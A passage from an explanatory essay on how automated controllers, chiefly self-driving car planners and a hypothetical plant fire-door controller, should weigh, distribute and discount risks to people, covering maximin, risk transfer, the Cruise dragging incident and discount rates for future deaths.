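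The equality score for waiting improves when the injuries get worse. If the thirty injuries were as bad as death, everyone would bear the same risk and the score would be a perfect 0, although nobody would be better off. The result also depends on who is on the list. Each additional person who is in no danger under either option adds 0.9 to the score for closing the doors and, at the higher injury weight, 1.298 to the score for waiting. With fifty such people on the list, the equality rule favors closing the doors. With enough of them, it always gives the same answer as the sum rule, so a designer who wants a different result has to justify leaving the unaffected people out.

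### Choosing without knowing who you are

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Leben proposed using maximin alone, in an algorithm based on John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. In Leben's version, as Geisslinger and colleagues summarise it, the car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action, then takes the action they would all agree to if none of them knew which person they were. Leben argues that self-interested people would choose the action that maximises the lowest chance of survival. In the plant, that chance is 0.1 if the controller closes the doors and 0.9 if it waits, so it waits.

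Geoff Keeling criticised Leben's algorithm in 2018. One weakness is that it considers only survival. Suppose braking gives a pedestrian a 95% chance of survival with no lasting injury, while swerving raises the chance to 96% but leaves the pedestrian paralysed. The algorithm would swerve. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid this by treating the probability of a collision and the harm it causes as separate quantities.

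Keeling also objects that maximin gives too much weight to the person who is worst off. Suppose one person has a 10% chance of survival and twenty others are safe. If swerving raised that person's chance to 11% but cut everyone else's to 12%, the algorithm would swerve, increasing expected deaths from 0.9 to about 18.5.

The veil of ignorance doesn't lead to maximin by itself either. At the higher injury weight, somebody with an equal chance of being any of the 35 people in the plant would face an average risk of 0.026 if the doors closed and 0.037 if the controller waited. If they wanted the lowest expected harm, they would close the doors, as the sum rule requires. They would choose maximin only if they feared the worst position so much that the other 34 positions hardly mattered to them. Such extreme caution might be reasonable if they didn't know the probabilities, which is the situation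 Geisslinger and colleagues say maximin is for. But Leben's car has already estimated everyone's chance of survival.

### A planner that shares risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) turned the weighted formula into a working motion planner. The car generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each one. It then groups the paths, separating those that are physically impossible, those that lead to a collision and those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. It takes the path with the lowest cost from the best group that isn't empty.

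This gives the planner a risk limit and a way to choose when every option exceeds it. If some paths meet the limit, the car balances risk against speed and comfort. If none do, it minimises the risk score alone. In the plant, a limit of 0.2 per person would rule out closing the doors. A limit of 0.05 would rule out both options, so the controller would have to use the formula to choose between them.

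Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner, with its principles weighted equally, in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car was about as safe with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, and other people were at lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. TUM (2023), the university where the planner was developed, presented it as the first ethical algorithm to share out risk fairly.

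The simulated accidents support this less clearly. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same total harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the difference between the estimated risks and the accident results to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They may be right, but the evidence that the ethical planner better protects pedestrians and cyclists still comes mainly from the planner's own risk estimates.

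The test left out a further principle, responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. This principle gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. The formula for it in the 2022 version is flawed because it divides the total risk by the number of road users but does not divide the discount for responsibility. With ten road users and a responsibility of 0.2, each unit of risk to the careless pedestrian adds 0.1 to the cost through the averaged risk and subtracts 0.2 through the discount. Endangering the pedestrian would therefore lower the total cost unless the equality and maximin terms outweighed the difference. Dividing the discount by the number of road users as well would fix this.

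### Principles that conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports their objection that some of the planner's principles had been taken out of context and could directly oppose each other. In the treatment of responsibility, for example, the careless pedestrian's risk counts for less in the total but has full weight in the equality and maximin terms.

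The weights are there to settle conflicts between principles, so a conflict is not in itself a defect. But the designer needs a reason for the weights, even equal ones, because their effect depends on how the formula scales each score. The 2022 planner divides the total risk by the number of people and the equality score by the number of pairs. In the plant, with the higher injury weight, it would close the doors if the total had more than about 2.9 times the weight of equality. Under the 2021 formula, which leaves out those divisions, the total would need more than about 49 times equality's weight. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example and want society to agree on the final values. People asked to agree on them would need to see how the weights affect decisions in particular cases, because the numbers mean little by themselves.

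### Seeing the risk from the other side

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the earlier planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose a driverless car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The car may rate the manoeuvre as safe because it can track both vehicles, but the other driver has had no warning. For each encounter, their planner therefore estimates the risk to the car, given its data on the other road user, and separately the risk to the other road user, given what that person probably knows about the car.

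Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three settings. The egoistic setting minimises the first risk, the altruistic setting the second, and the collective setting the average of the two. The 683 simulated scenarios were 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 scenes recorded on an American highway. They ran each scenario seven times, varying how uncertain the other road users were about the car's movements.

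Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. Those percentages have different baselines, so we can't tell from them alone whether total risk fell. Tolksdorf and colleagues also measured total risk, and it was equal or lower under the collective setting in every comparison. At the T-junctions, the car made almost the same progress under both settings, travelling about 52 metres on average.

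The altruistic setting performed worst overall. It put the car's passengers at much higher risk without consistently protecting others much better than the collective setting did. A designer who wants to protect pedestrians therefore has no good reason to give the passengers a weight of zero.

Some of the reduction may not correspond to fewer injuries, because the two estimates of the risk of the same collision differ partly due to what each driver can predict. The car merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict it well, but slowed down and waited for a larger one when they could not. Waiting should make the car less alarming, and it could prevent accidents if surprised drivers make mistakes. The simulation could not test this, because the other vehicles followed fixed paths whatever the car did. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, since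 good models of it do not yet exist.

### Learning the trade-off

A planner can also learn how to balance risk against progress. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a driving program by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The reward covers ordinary driving aims such as efficiency. A separate cost, based on the Geisslinger formulation, combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm. The program maximises its expected reward $J$ while keeping its expected total cost $D$ below a limit $\eta$. Training does this by seeking

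$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \bigl[J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta)\bigr]$$

where $\pi$ is the driving policy and $\lambda$ is a penalty that rises while the policy exceeds the limit. Dangerous situations are rare in recorded traffic, so the training repeats them more often than their frequency would justify. Li and Okhrin report that, on real traffic data with pedestrians and cyclists, their program reduced ethical risk more than the methods they compared it with and kept up its driving performance.

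The designer chooses $\eta$, but training determines $\lambda$, the amount of driving reward the program gives up to avoid one unit of risk. This makes $\lambda$ another unstated trade-off of the kind Bontempi's method is meant to recover. Because the limit applies to average risk, a policy could meet it by driving very safely on most trips and dangerously on a few. A designer who cares about each person's risk would need a separate limit on it.

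### Caution about the outcome

Even a designer who doesn't care how risk is distributed might want the controller to be cautious about the total outcome. Thoma (2022) points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that most artificial agents are designed to be risk-neutral. They maximise the expected value of whatever goal the designer gave them, whereas people often accept a lower expected value to avoid a bad result.

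Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre with one team and two accidents. At the first, the team would certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second would save more people in expectation, 1.5 against 1. Thoma thinks a human coordinator could still choose the first, to be sure of saving somebody, without being irrational or immoral.

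A simple way to program such caution is to score each option by a weighted average of its worst outcome, with weight $c$, and its expected outcome, with weight $1-c$. With $c = 0$ the controller is risk-neutral, and with $c = 1$ it considers only the worst case. The rescue centre sends its team to the first accident if $c$ is above one third.

The plant is far more sensitive. With an injury weight of 0.1, the worst outcome of waiting is as bad as 8 deaths, and the worst outcome of closing the doors is 1 death. The controller closes the doors if

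$$0.8(1-c) + 8c > 0.9(1-c) + c$$

which is true for any $c$ above about 0.014. Caution about the total outcome therefore has the opposite effect from concern for the worst-placed person, which favours waiting. An instruction to "avoid the worst case" is ambiguous until the designer says whether it means the worst case for the group or for an individual. If the function already makes deaths in one disaster count for more than separate deaths, adding $c$ also penalises the explosion twice.

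### When to run a red light

Safety engineers often express caution through a risk matrix, a table that rates each combination of frequency and severity. In *Stop at red?*, Lopez-Miguel (2023) uses the matrix from IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, to decide when a driverless car may run a red light. In that matrix, an accident that kills one person is unacceptable if its frequency is above 1 in 10,000, but tolerable if its frequency is "remote", between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

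The car in the example has a 50-minute trip and faces a one-minute red light. Its utility is 1 divided by the travel time. If the only consequence of an accident were that the car never arrived, it would stop only when the chance of an accident was above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Lopez-Miguel therefore adds a penalty $M$ for an accident, which he calls a risk-aversion factor. To make the car stop when the chance of an accident is 5 in a million, in the middle of the "remote" band, $M$ has to be above 78.4. The numbers are invented to show the method.

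The car still maximises expected utility, and $M$ only sets how bad an accident is compared with a delay, so $M$ does not make the car averse to risk, despite its name. When $M$ is 78.4, an accident counts as much as 200,000 one-minute waits, or about 3,300 hours. The American transport values put one death at about 628,000 hours of delay. If the accident killed one person, this supposedly cautious car would value that life at less than a hundredth of the official figure.

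Dividing by travel time creates another problem, because a minute then matters much more on a short trip. With the same $M$, a car on a ten-minute trip would run the light at a crash risk of up to about 1 in 8,600, about 23 times the risk it would accept on the longer trip. The matrix also rates how often accidents happen, but the car applies the limit to a single crossing. A car that ran 1,000 red lights a year at just under 5 in a million each would have almost a 1-in-200 chance of a crash every year.

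Lopez-Miguel himself raises a more general difficulty. Running a red light may be safe for one car because the others obey the signals. If every car made the same calculation, crossing on green would become more dangerous, and cars might eventually run red lights and stop at green ones.

### One choice or a policy

The number of machines can matter even when the machines don't affect each other. A manufacturer that installs the same program in thousands of machines settles all their decisions at once. Thoma asks whether such a machine acts on behalf of its user, who faces one decision, or on behalf of designers and regulators, who are responsible for all the decisions.

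Her rescue centre shows why the answer matters. Suppose a regulator must make the same choice for 100 independent pairs of accidents. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Preferring the certain rescue seemed reasonable in a single case, but over 100 cases it would almost certainly lead to more deaths.

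The same holds in the plant. If we count only deaths, always waiting does better on average than always closing the doors, and the chance that it would do worse over 100 independent fires is under 1%. For a manufacturer that supplies many plants, this is a strong argument against giving extra weight to the worst case.

But this argument depends on the fires being independent. If every controller underestimates the chance of an explosion in the same way, the mistakes add up instead of cancelling out. If the true chance is 0.2 instead of 0.1, waiting would kill 100 people on average, while closing the doors would kill 90. A designer who judges the program as a policy therefore has less reason to worry about bad luck in one plant but more reason to worry about an error in the software that all the plants share.

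Thoma doesn't think the policy view always prevails. If the law holds the individual user responsible, it seems unfair to blame that person for a choice that only makes sense across many machines. If a controller waited and five people died, the plant manager could hardly comfort their families with the results from 99 other plants. But this is a reason to put more of the responsibility on the manufacturer, which chose the policy. Making every controller more cautious would spare managers some blame but lead to more deaths.

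### Risk transfer

A policy that reduces the total risk can still leave some people worse off. Menon and Alexander (2018) argue in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* that designers have to justify moving risk from some people to others even when the total risk falls. They imagine driverless cars that have fewer collisions than human drivers but always hit the smaller pedestrian when they cannot avoid a crash.

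Suppose a town has 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 1,000 are small, and human drivers kill ten pedestrians a year, including one small one. If autonomous cars instead killed five a year, all of them small, deaths would halve, but a small pedestrian's annual risk of being killed would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. If the cars killed only one pedestrian a year, always a small one, small pedestrians would face the same risk as before but bear all the remaining risk. Menon and Alexander think both changes need justification. The first needs a much stronger one because it kills people who would otherwise have lived.

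Such a transfer can be acceptable, as with vaccination. Menon and Alexander point out that compulsory programmes reduce deaths overall but harm a small number of vulnerable people. Those people often don't know in advance that they are vulnerable, and everyone benefits when a disease stops spreading. The small pedestrians, however, are easy to identify, and the cars protect other people at their expense.

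Car makers have shifted risk onto other road users before. Bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, increase the danger to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues note that the European Union banned them for this reason. Software can also shift risk, but without a visible part for a regulator to ban. In a 2014 patent, Google described how a car could position itself in its lane to minimise its own exposure to risk. The company later said its priority was to avoid hitting unprotected road users.

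Menon and Alexander distinguish two ways to share out improvements. "Fairness in improvement" reduces every risk by a similar amount, while "fairness in outcome" concentrates on the greatest risks. Suppose a fleet of vehicles kills 60 cyclists and 20 passengers a year, and engineers can prevent 20 deaths in either group or split between them. Fairness in improvement would leave 50 cyclists and 10 passengers dead, and fairness in outcome would leave 40 and 20. The total is the same, but fairness in outcome does more for the cyclists, who are in greater danger and don't ride in the vehicles. The passengers could complain that they gain nothing, though they would be no worse off.

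The same reasoning supports the extra risk of 7.5 to 8.7% that the car's passengers accept in Tolksdorf and colleagues' simulations. The passengers benefit from the trip and bring the danger onto the road. They could still consent only if somebody told them how the car behaves, and Menon and Alexander suggest making this explanation part of a vehicle's certification.

In the plant, waiting for the worker also transfers risk. With an injury weight of 0.1, it lowers the total risk, but it endangers four colleagues and thirty other people who would have been safe with the doors closed. If the thirty work at the plant, they can reasonably accept this, because the controller would also wait for them. If they live across the street and never go through the fire doors, they bear the risk without getting that protection, and the plant's owner should at least have asked them before installing the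 controller.

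## How far into the future consequences count

The explosion in the plant could harm the people across the street long after the fire is out, for example by spreading a chemical that causes cancer. How much a controller counts that harm depends on its planning horizon (how far ahead it predicts when it compares actions) and on the weight it gives to later outcomes. A driverless car may predict only a few seconds ahead.

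### The next few seconds

The planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues used to compare selfish and altruistic cars looks two seconds ahead in their published examples. It works out a path for those two seconds, carries out the first step and plans again with new sensor data. Whether two seconds is enough depends on the car's speed. Suppose a car travels at speed $v$, looks $T$ seconds ahead and can slow down at a rate $b$. It first takes account of a stationary object when the object is $vT$ away, and it needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. It can therefore stop in time only if

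$$v \le 2bT$$

With a horizon of 2 seconds and firm braking of 5 metres per second squared, the highest speed from which a car can stop in time is 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. Two seconds was therefore enough for the simulated cars, which had target speeds of 10 or 15 metres per second. At 120 km/h with the same braking, a car would have to look 3.3 seconds ahead, even if it reacted instantly. With a shorter horizon, it could enter what the roboticists Fraichard and Asama, whom Goodall cites, call an inevitable collision state, from which every possible path ends in a crash.

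Looking further ahead helps only if the predictions are good. Tolksdorf and colleagues used a neural network to predict the paths of other vehicles, and even within two seconds it often produced physically impossible ones. In those cases, they assumed that the vehicle would keep its speed and rate of turn, and made the prediction less certain with each step.

Planners also give later risks less weight within the horizon. Geisslinger and colleagues multiply the risk at time step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1, so the total becomes

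$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R_t$$

Their main reason for discounting later harms is that a car can usually brake or swerve to avoid a danger five seconds away, but is less likely to avoid one half a second away. We can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the car doesn't find a way out at a given step, so the chance that the danger remains after $t$ steps is $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and steps of a tenth of a second, a risk half a second away has a weight of 0.59, and one five seconds away has a weight of 0.005.

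This reasoning fails when the car cannot avoid the later danger. Suppose its brakes have failed and it must hit either one person in half a second or three people in five seconds. The discounted scores are 0.59 and 0.015, so the car steers toward the three people. The weight given to a future risk also depends on the length of a step. If an engineer shortens each step from a tenth to a twentieth of a second and leaves $\gamma$ at 0.9, the weight of the same risk half a second away drops from 0.59 to 0.35.

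Geisslinger and colleagues also mention that predictions become less certain further into the future. That is a poor reason for an extra discount on later consequences, because the probability of a collision should already account for that uncertainty.

Economists discount future outcomes for other reasons, such as expecting people to be richer, and designers need to keep the two kinds of discounting separate. With a discount factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second, a harm one minute away has less than a billionth of a billionth of its full weight. A controller that applied this factor to everything would give almost no weight to a cancer 20 years away, even though no later braking or steering could prevent it.

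### After the collision

Serious harm can also come just after the event a controller's designers had in mind. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres), according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. She survived with severe injuries.

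*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing from the investigation reports Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after it hit the pedestrian and started moving again a twentieth of a second later. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. One wheel spun because her body resisted the car's motion. The software treated this as a fault and slowed the car, which came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. If the software had not slowed the car, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

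Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the federal road safety regulator, explains that the company's cars would pull over after many collisions and stay put after others, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. In this case the software mistook the collision for a side impact. Cruise's designers had thought about what the car should do after a crash, but they let it act on a single hasty classification.

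A longer planning horizon would not have prevented the dragging. The car's model had no person under the wheels, so it would have predicted a safe trip to the kerb however far ahead it looked. The car needed to allow for the chance that its model was wrong. Suppose it had waited a minute for a remote assistant and held up 20 people. At the American values for time and life, that delay would have cost about $7. If we count being dragged as a level 4 injury, a 1-in-500,000 chance of dragging somebody has the same cost. The car should wait whenever the chance is higher than 1 in 500,000, leaving aside the danger of another vehicle hitting the stopped taxi. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also suggests waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian.

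The car had also missed an earlier warning because its software did not account for collisions between other road users. Almost five seconds before it hit the pedestrian, its predictions were consistent with a collision between her and the other driver. The planner of Tolksdorf and colleagues also leaves out these collisions, on the assumption that the car's movements don't affect them. But such a collision can throw one of the people involved in front of the car.

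### Deaths and illnesses that come later

Some victims die long after the accident. Road statistics in many countries count a death only if it happens within 30 days of the crash. A controller that learns from such records will treat anyone who dies later as a survivor with a serious injury.

Disabilities can last for decades, so the severity weights already depend on how much future years count. The 4% discount in the American weights doesn't change the weight of an injury that permanently lowers a person's quality of life by a constant amount, because it reduces the loss from the injury and the loss from death in the same proportion. It does change the weight of injuries whose effects vary over time. For somebody with 40 years left, a broken leg that halves their quality of life for the first year has a weight of 0.0125 without the discount and about 0.024 with it. A damaged joint that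 causes no trouble for 20 years and then lowers their quality of life to 0.9 has a weight of 0.05 without the discount and about 0.031 with it. A designer who uses the American weights is therefore discounting the future, even if the controller's software contains no discount rate.

Illnesses that develop slowly are harder to include, because accident records rarely contain them. Asbestos, for example, can cause cancer decades after somebody breathes it in. Suppose the plant explosion would also expose 200 neighbours to a chemical that gives each of them a 1% chance of a fatal illness in 20 years. With a severity weight of 0.1 for the thirty injuries, the expected cost of waiting for the worker is then

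$$0.1 \times (5 + 30 \times 0.1 + 200 \times 0.01) = 1.0$$

Closing the doors still costs 0.9, so the controller shuts them on the worker. Without the neighbours, waiting would have cost only 0.8.

Nobody could check this decision later by counting deaths in the neighbourhood. If about 50 of the 200 neighbours would die of cancer anyway, two more deaths would not stand out. The 1% estimate has to come from toxicology or from studies of much larger groups.

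A death in 20 years also takes away less life than a death today. If everyone involved has 40 years left, the illness takes 20 of those years from each victim. A designer who counts years of life lost would therefore halve the neighbours' share of the loss from 0.2 to 0.1, and the two options would tie.

### How people respond

A controller's decisions can also change how people behave. Programming cars to aim for helmeted motorcyclists, as in Goodall's example, would discourage people from wearing helmets, according to Gerdes and Thornton's *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*. Targeting safer cars could likewise discourage people from buying them. A motorcyclist writing for Zócalo Public Square says they might stop wearing a helmet if cars targeted riders who had one, and cites an official estimate that helmets reduce deaths by 22 to 42%.

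The incentive is weak for a rider who thinks it through. Suppose a helmet cuts the chance of dying in a crash by a fraction $h$. Going without one is safer only if wearing it makes a rider a target so often that it raises their chance of a crash by more than

$$\frac{h}{1-h}$$

which is 28% at the lowest estimate and 72% at the highest. Cars will hardly ever have to choose between two motorcyclists, so a helmet would still be worth wearing.

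But riders may misjudge the risk, and only a few would have to stop wearing helmets to cancel the benefit. Suppose each rider has a 1% chance of a crash in a year, and a crash kills 10% of riders without helmets and 7% of riders with them. Each time a car hits the helmeted rider instead of the other, it prevents 0.03 expected deaths. Each person who stops wearing a helmet adds 0.0003 expected deaths a year. If cars faced this choice once a year, a hundred riders giving up their helmets would cancel the benefit.

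One crash hardly changes how many people wear helmets, so a single car cannot take this effect into account. The effect comes from the policy all the cars follow, and the designer has to deal with it by making the cars ignore helmets. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, apply the same reasoning to killing one patient to save five. The immediate consequences may favour it, but Card and Smith think nobody who considered all the consequences would adopt it as a policy. People would presumably start to avoid hospitals.

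A utility function can also affect whether people use the machine. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys in the United States for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy a car on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both to save more people and 50 for one that would always protect them.

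People want others to ride in self-sacrificing cars but prefer not to themselves, which Bonnefon and colleagues call a social dilemma. A law could require every car to minimise deaths, but most participants did not want one. When asked how likely they were to buy a driverless car, their median answer was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that the law could delay the adoption of safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

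A law requiring driverless cars to minimise deaths could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed their adoption even slightly. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year if they did all the driving, while driverless cars would kill 10 if they protected their passengers, or 9.9 if they minimised deaths. If driverless cars would otherwise do half the driving, the law would increase total deaths if it reduced their share from 50% to 49.9%.

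The surveys are weak evidence of how many people such a law would put off. The participants were judging a product that nobody could buy in 2015, right after imagining that it would kill them. Today's driverless cars are mostly taxis, and a passenger who orders one doesn't choose its software. Manufacturers could also use the argument to excuse almost anything that sells cars, including software that endangers cyclists to save passengers a few minutes. A manufacturer that wants to favour its passengers for this reason should have to show that the effect on sales is real, since pedestrians would bear the risk.

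### Accepting risk now to save lives later

Adoption also matters when a new machine is still more dangerous than the people it would replace. Menon and Alexander describe "long-term risk benefit", in which a developer accepts a higher short-term risk if it can demonstrate that this will save lives overall. They want the developer to justify the decision explicitly in the safety case, the document that sets out why a system is safe enough to use. They would use the approach only to adjust other ways of distributing risk.

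One argument for deploying machines early is that it takes a lot of driving to prove that they are safe. Goodall reports a calculation based on American data from 2009, when human-driven vehicles were involved in one fatal crash for every 65 million miles. A machine that was exactly as dangerous would drive $m$ million miles without a fatal crash with probability

$$P = e^{-m/65}$$

A developer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 99% confident that its cars were safer than human drivers. It would have to use public roads to collect those miles, although it could keep a human safety driver in each car.

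Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region. If driverless cars replace them now, the cars will kill 120 people in each of the first two years, while engineers fix the cars' faults, and 60 a year after that. If the region waits six years, testing elsewhere will have improved the cars enough that they kill 60 people a year from the start. A third possibility is that the region adopts the cars now, the early deaths cause a scandal, and the government bans the cars from the third year to the tenth.

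| Policy | Deaths per year, years 1–2 | Years 3–6 | Years 7–10 | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 120 | 60 | 60 | 720 |
| Wait six years | 100 | 100 | 60 | 840 |
| Deploy now, then a ban | 120 | 100 | 100 | 1,040 |

Deploying now saves 120 lives if all goes well but causes 200 more deaths if it leads to a ban, so it is the better choice only if the chance of a ban is below 37.5%. Even then, 40 more people die in the first two years than if humans had kept driving, and few of them will have agreed to take part in the experiment.

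Cruise's history shows that the danger of a setback is real. The company left the dragging out of its report to the federal regulator and later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise paused its driverless fleet within a month of the accident and had ceased operations by the time the regulator closed its investigation in January 2025. We can't tell how much of this was due to the accident itself and how much to the company's conduct afterwards.

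The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people die because the public holds machines to a higher standard than human drivers. Over more than 220 million miles, the driverless taxis run by Waymo have had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads. This is a strong argument for adopting those cars faster. But it doesn't support deploying a machine early when it is more dangerous than human drivers, because Waymo's passengers and neighbours don't have to accept extra risk now for a later benefit.

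### Discounting future deaths

In the plant, the choice depends on how much a death in 20 years counts compared with a death today. With a yearly discount rate $r$, waiting for the worker costs

$$0.8 + \frac{0.2}{(1+r)^{20}}$$

This equals 0.9 when $(1+r)^{20} = 2$, which gives a rate of about 3.5%. The controller shuts the doors at lower rates and waits at higher rates.

Governments often base their rates on a formula from the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the theory behind it in 1928:

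$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here $\delta$ is the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later, and $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person. The parameter $\eta$ measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If $\eta$ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for somebody twice as rich.

The British Treasury's 2022 Green Book, its guide to judging public projects, uses 1.5% for the first term, which includes an allowance for catastrophes that would wipe out a project's benefits. It adds 2% for growth, giving a discount rate of 3.5%. The US government's main guidance for regulations used rates of 3% and 7% from 2003. The Biden administration lowered the rate to 2% in 2023, and the Trump administration restored the older guidance in 2025.

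| Yearly discount rate | Cost of the neighbours' illness | Total cost of waiting | Choice in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | 1.000 | Close the doors |
| 1.5% | 0.148 | 0.948 | Close the doors |
| 2% | 0.135 | 0.935 | Close the doors |
| 3% | 0.111 | 0.911 | Close the doors |
| 3.5% | 0.101 | 0.901 | Close the doors |
| 7% | 0.052 | 0.852 | Wait |

The growth term makes sense for money but not for deaths. A thousand pounds will matter less to the neighbours if they are richer in 20 years, but dying will be just as bad for them. The Green Book therefore leaves growth out when it discounts risks to health and life, and uses a rate of 1.5%. An analyst who converts deaths into money should get much the same result, because the value of a statistical life rises roughly in line with income. If incomes grow by 2% a year, discounting money at 3.5% amounts to discounting lives at about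 1.5%. Analysts who forget to raise the value of a life as incomes grow will discount future deaths too heavily.

That leaves pure time preference, which means caring less about wellbeing because it comes later. Ramsey himself thought this indefensible. The economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit, the philosopher who replied to Taurek, argued against it in a 1992 essay. In one of Parfit's examples, somebody leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a hundred years later. The cut hurts as much as it would have the next day. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the later injury counts for 1/31 as much, and at 7% for less than 1/800. Card and Smith compare distance in time with distance in space, since few people would say that a death matters less because it happens far away.

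Parfit and Cowen also argue that the usual reasons for discounting support more specific adjustments instead. If a future harm might never happen, we should assign it a lower probability. If people will be richer, we should give their money less weight. A discount rate is a poor substitute for either adjustment because it reduces the weight of every kind of harm at the same constant rate. In the plant example, some of the 200 neighbours may die of other causes before the illness develops, and the designer can estimate how many from life tables.

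Economists have several replies, including one about budgets from Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin in 1983. Suppose a government can save one life for $10 million, today or at any later date, and can earn 3% a year by investing the money. If it gives future lives full weight, it should invest the money for 24 years and save two people instead. But the same reasoning will apply again after 24 years, so it should never save anybody. Discounting lives at the same rate as money removes the paradox. The paradox is a serious problem for a health ministry, but the plant's controller cannot save two people later by letting the worker die now.

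Another reply is that without time preference the present generation would have to make enormous sacrifices, because a small yearly benefit to everyone who will ever live adds up to a huge total. Kenneth Arrow, among others, thought this was too much to ask of people. Parfit would answer that we should directly limit how much anyone has to sacrifice, since a discount rate would also excuse serious harm to future people that we could easily avoid. A similar problem arises at the plant even without future generations, because the worker makes the sacrifice.

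A third reply is that most people prefer benefits sooner, and a democratic government should respect that. It may be reasonable for people to discount their own future, but here the plant would be discounting somebody else's. Card and Smith point out that people who are not yet born cannot speak up for their interests, which arguably gives us a greater responsibility to think about them. The neighbours are alive and could speak for themselves, and few would agree that their deaths should count half as much because they will take 20 years to happen.

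The designer therefore has good reason to keep the discount rate for deaths close to zero. If that rate is below 3.5%, the plant's controller should shut the doors on the worker, unless the designer also considers how many years of life each victim loses.

### Effects nobody can foresee

Without discounting, there is no obvious point at which to stop counting consequences. If the worker survives, he may have a child, whose descendants could include a great doctor or a mass murderer. Even delaying his journey home could change which children other people have. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that nearly every choice about life and death has such effects, and that they will probably far outweigh the ones we can foresee. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we have almost no idea which acts are right.

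The usual reply is that a controller only needs to consider expected consequences. For every way that saving the worker could lead to a disaster, there is an equally likely way that letting him die could. If the distant effects have the same expected value for both actions, they cancel out and the controller can choose based on the foreseeable effects. Lenman doubts that ignorance entitles us to treat the two possibilities as equally likely. But a designer who refused to do so would have no better reason to shut the doors than to open them, and would have to ignore the worker's certain death because of descendants nobody can predict.

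In a 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for cases like the worker's descendants, which she calls simple cluelessness. She thinks the reply fails in cases of complex cluelessness, where we have particular reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms and cannot tell how to weigh them. One of her examples is a charity that prevents deaths from malaria, because saving lives also affects the size of the population, with consequences that might be good or bad.

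Automatic controllers installed in plants might prevent accidents for decades, but they might also lead towns to allow houses closer to dangerous sites. These effects may not cancel out. If a designer thinks the distant effects could favour either installing the controllers or leaving them out by as much as 0.5 expected deaths, a foreseeable difference of 0.1 does not settle which option is better.

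One response is to make a best guess and act on it, since refusing to guess also leads to a decision. Another is to hope that most effects fade over time, though some may grow. Card and Smith add that we are not completely ignorant, and that trying to help people is generally more likely to do good than trying to harm them. This point supports rescuing somebody when nothing else is at stake, but it is less useful in the plant, where both options are attempts to help.

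### Where to stop counting

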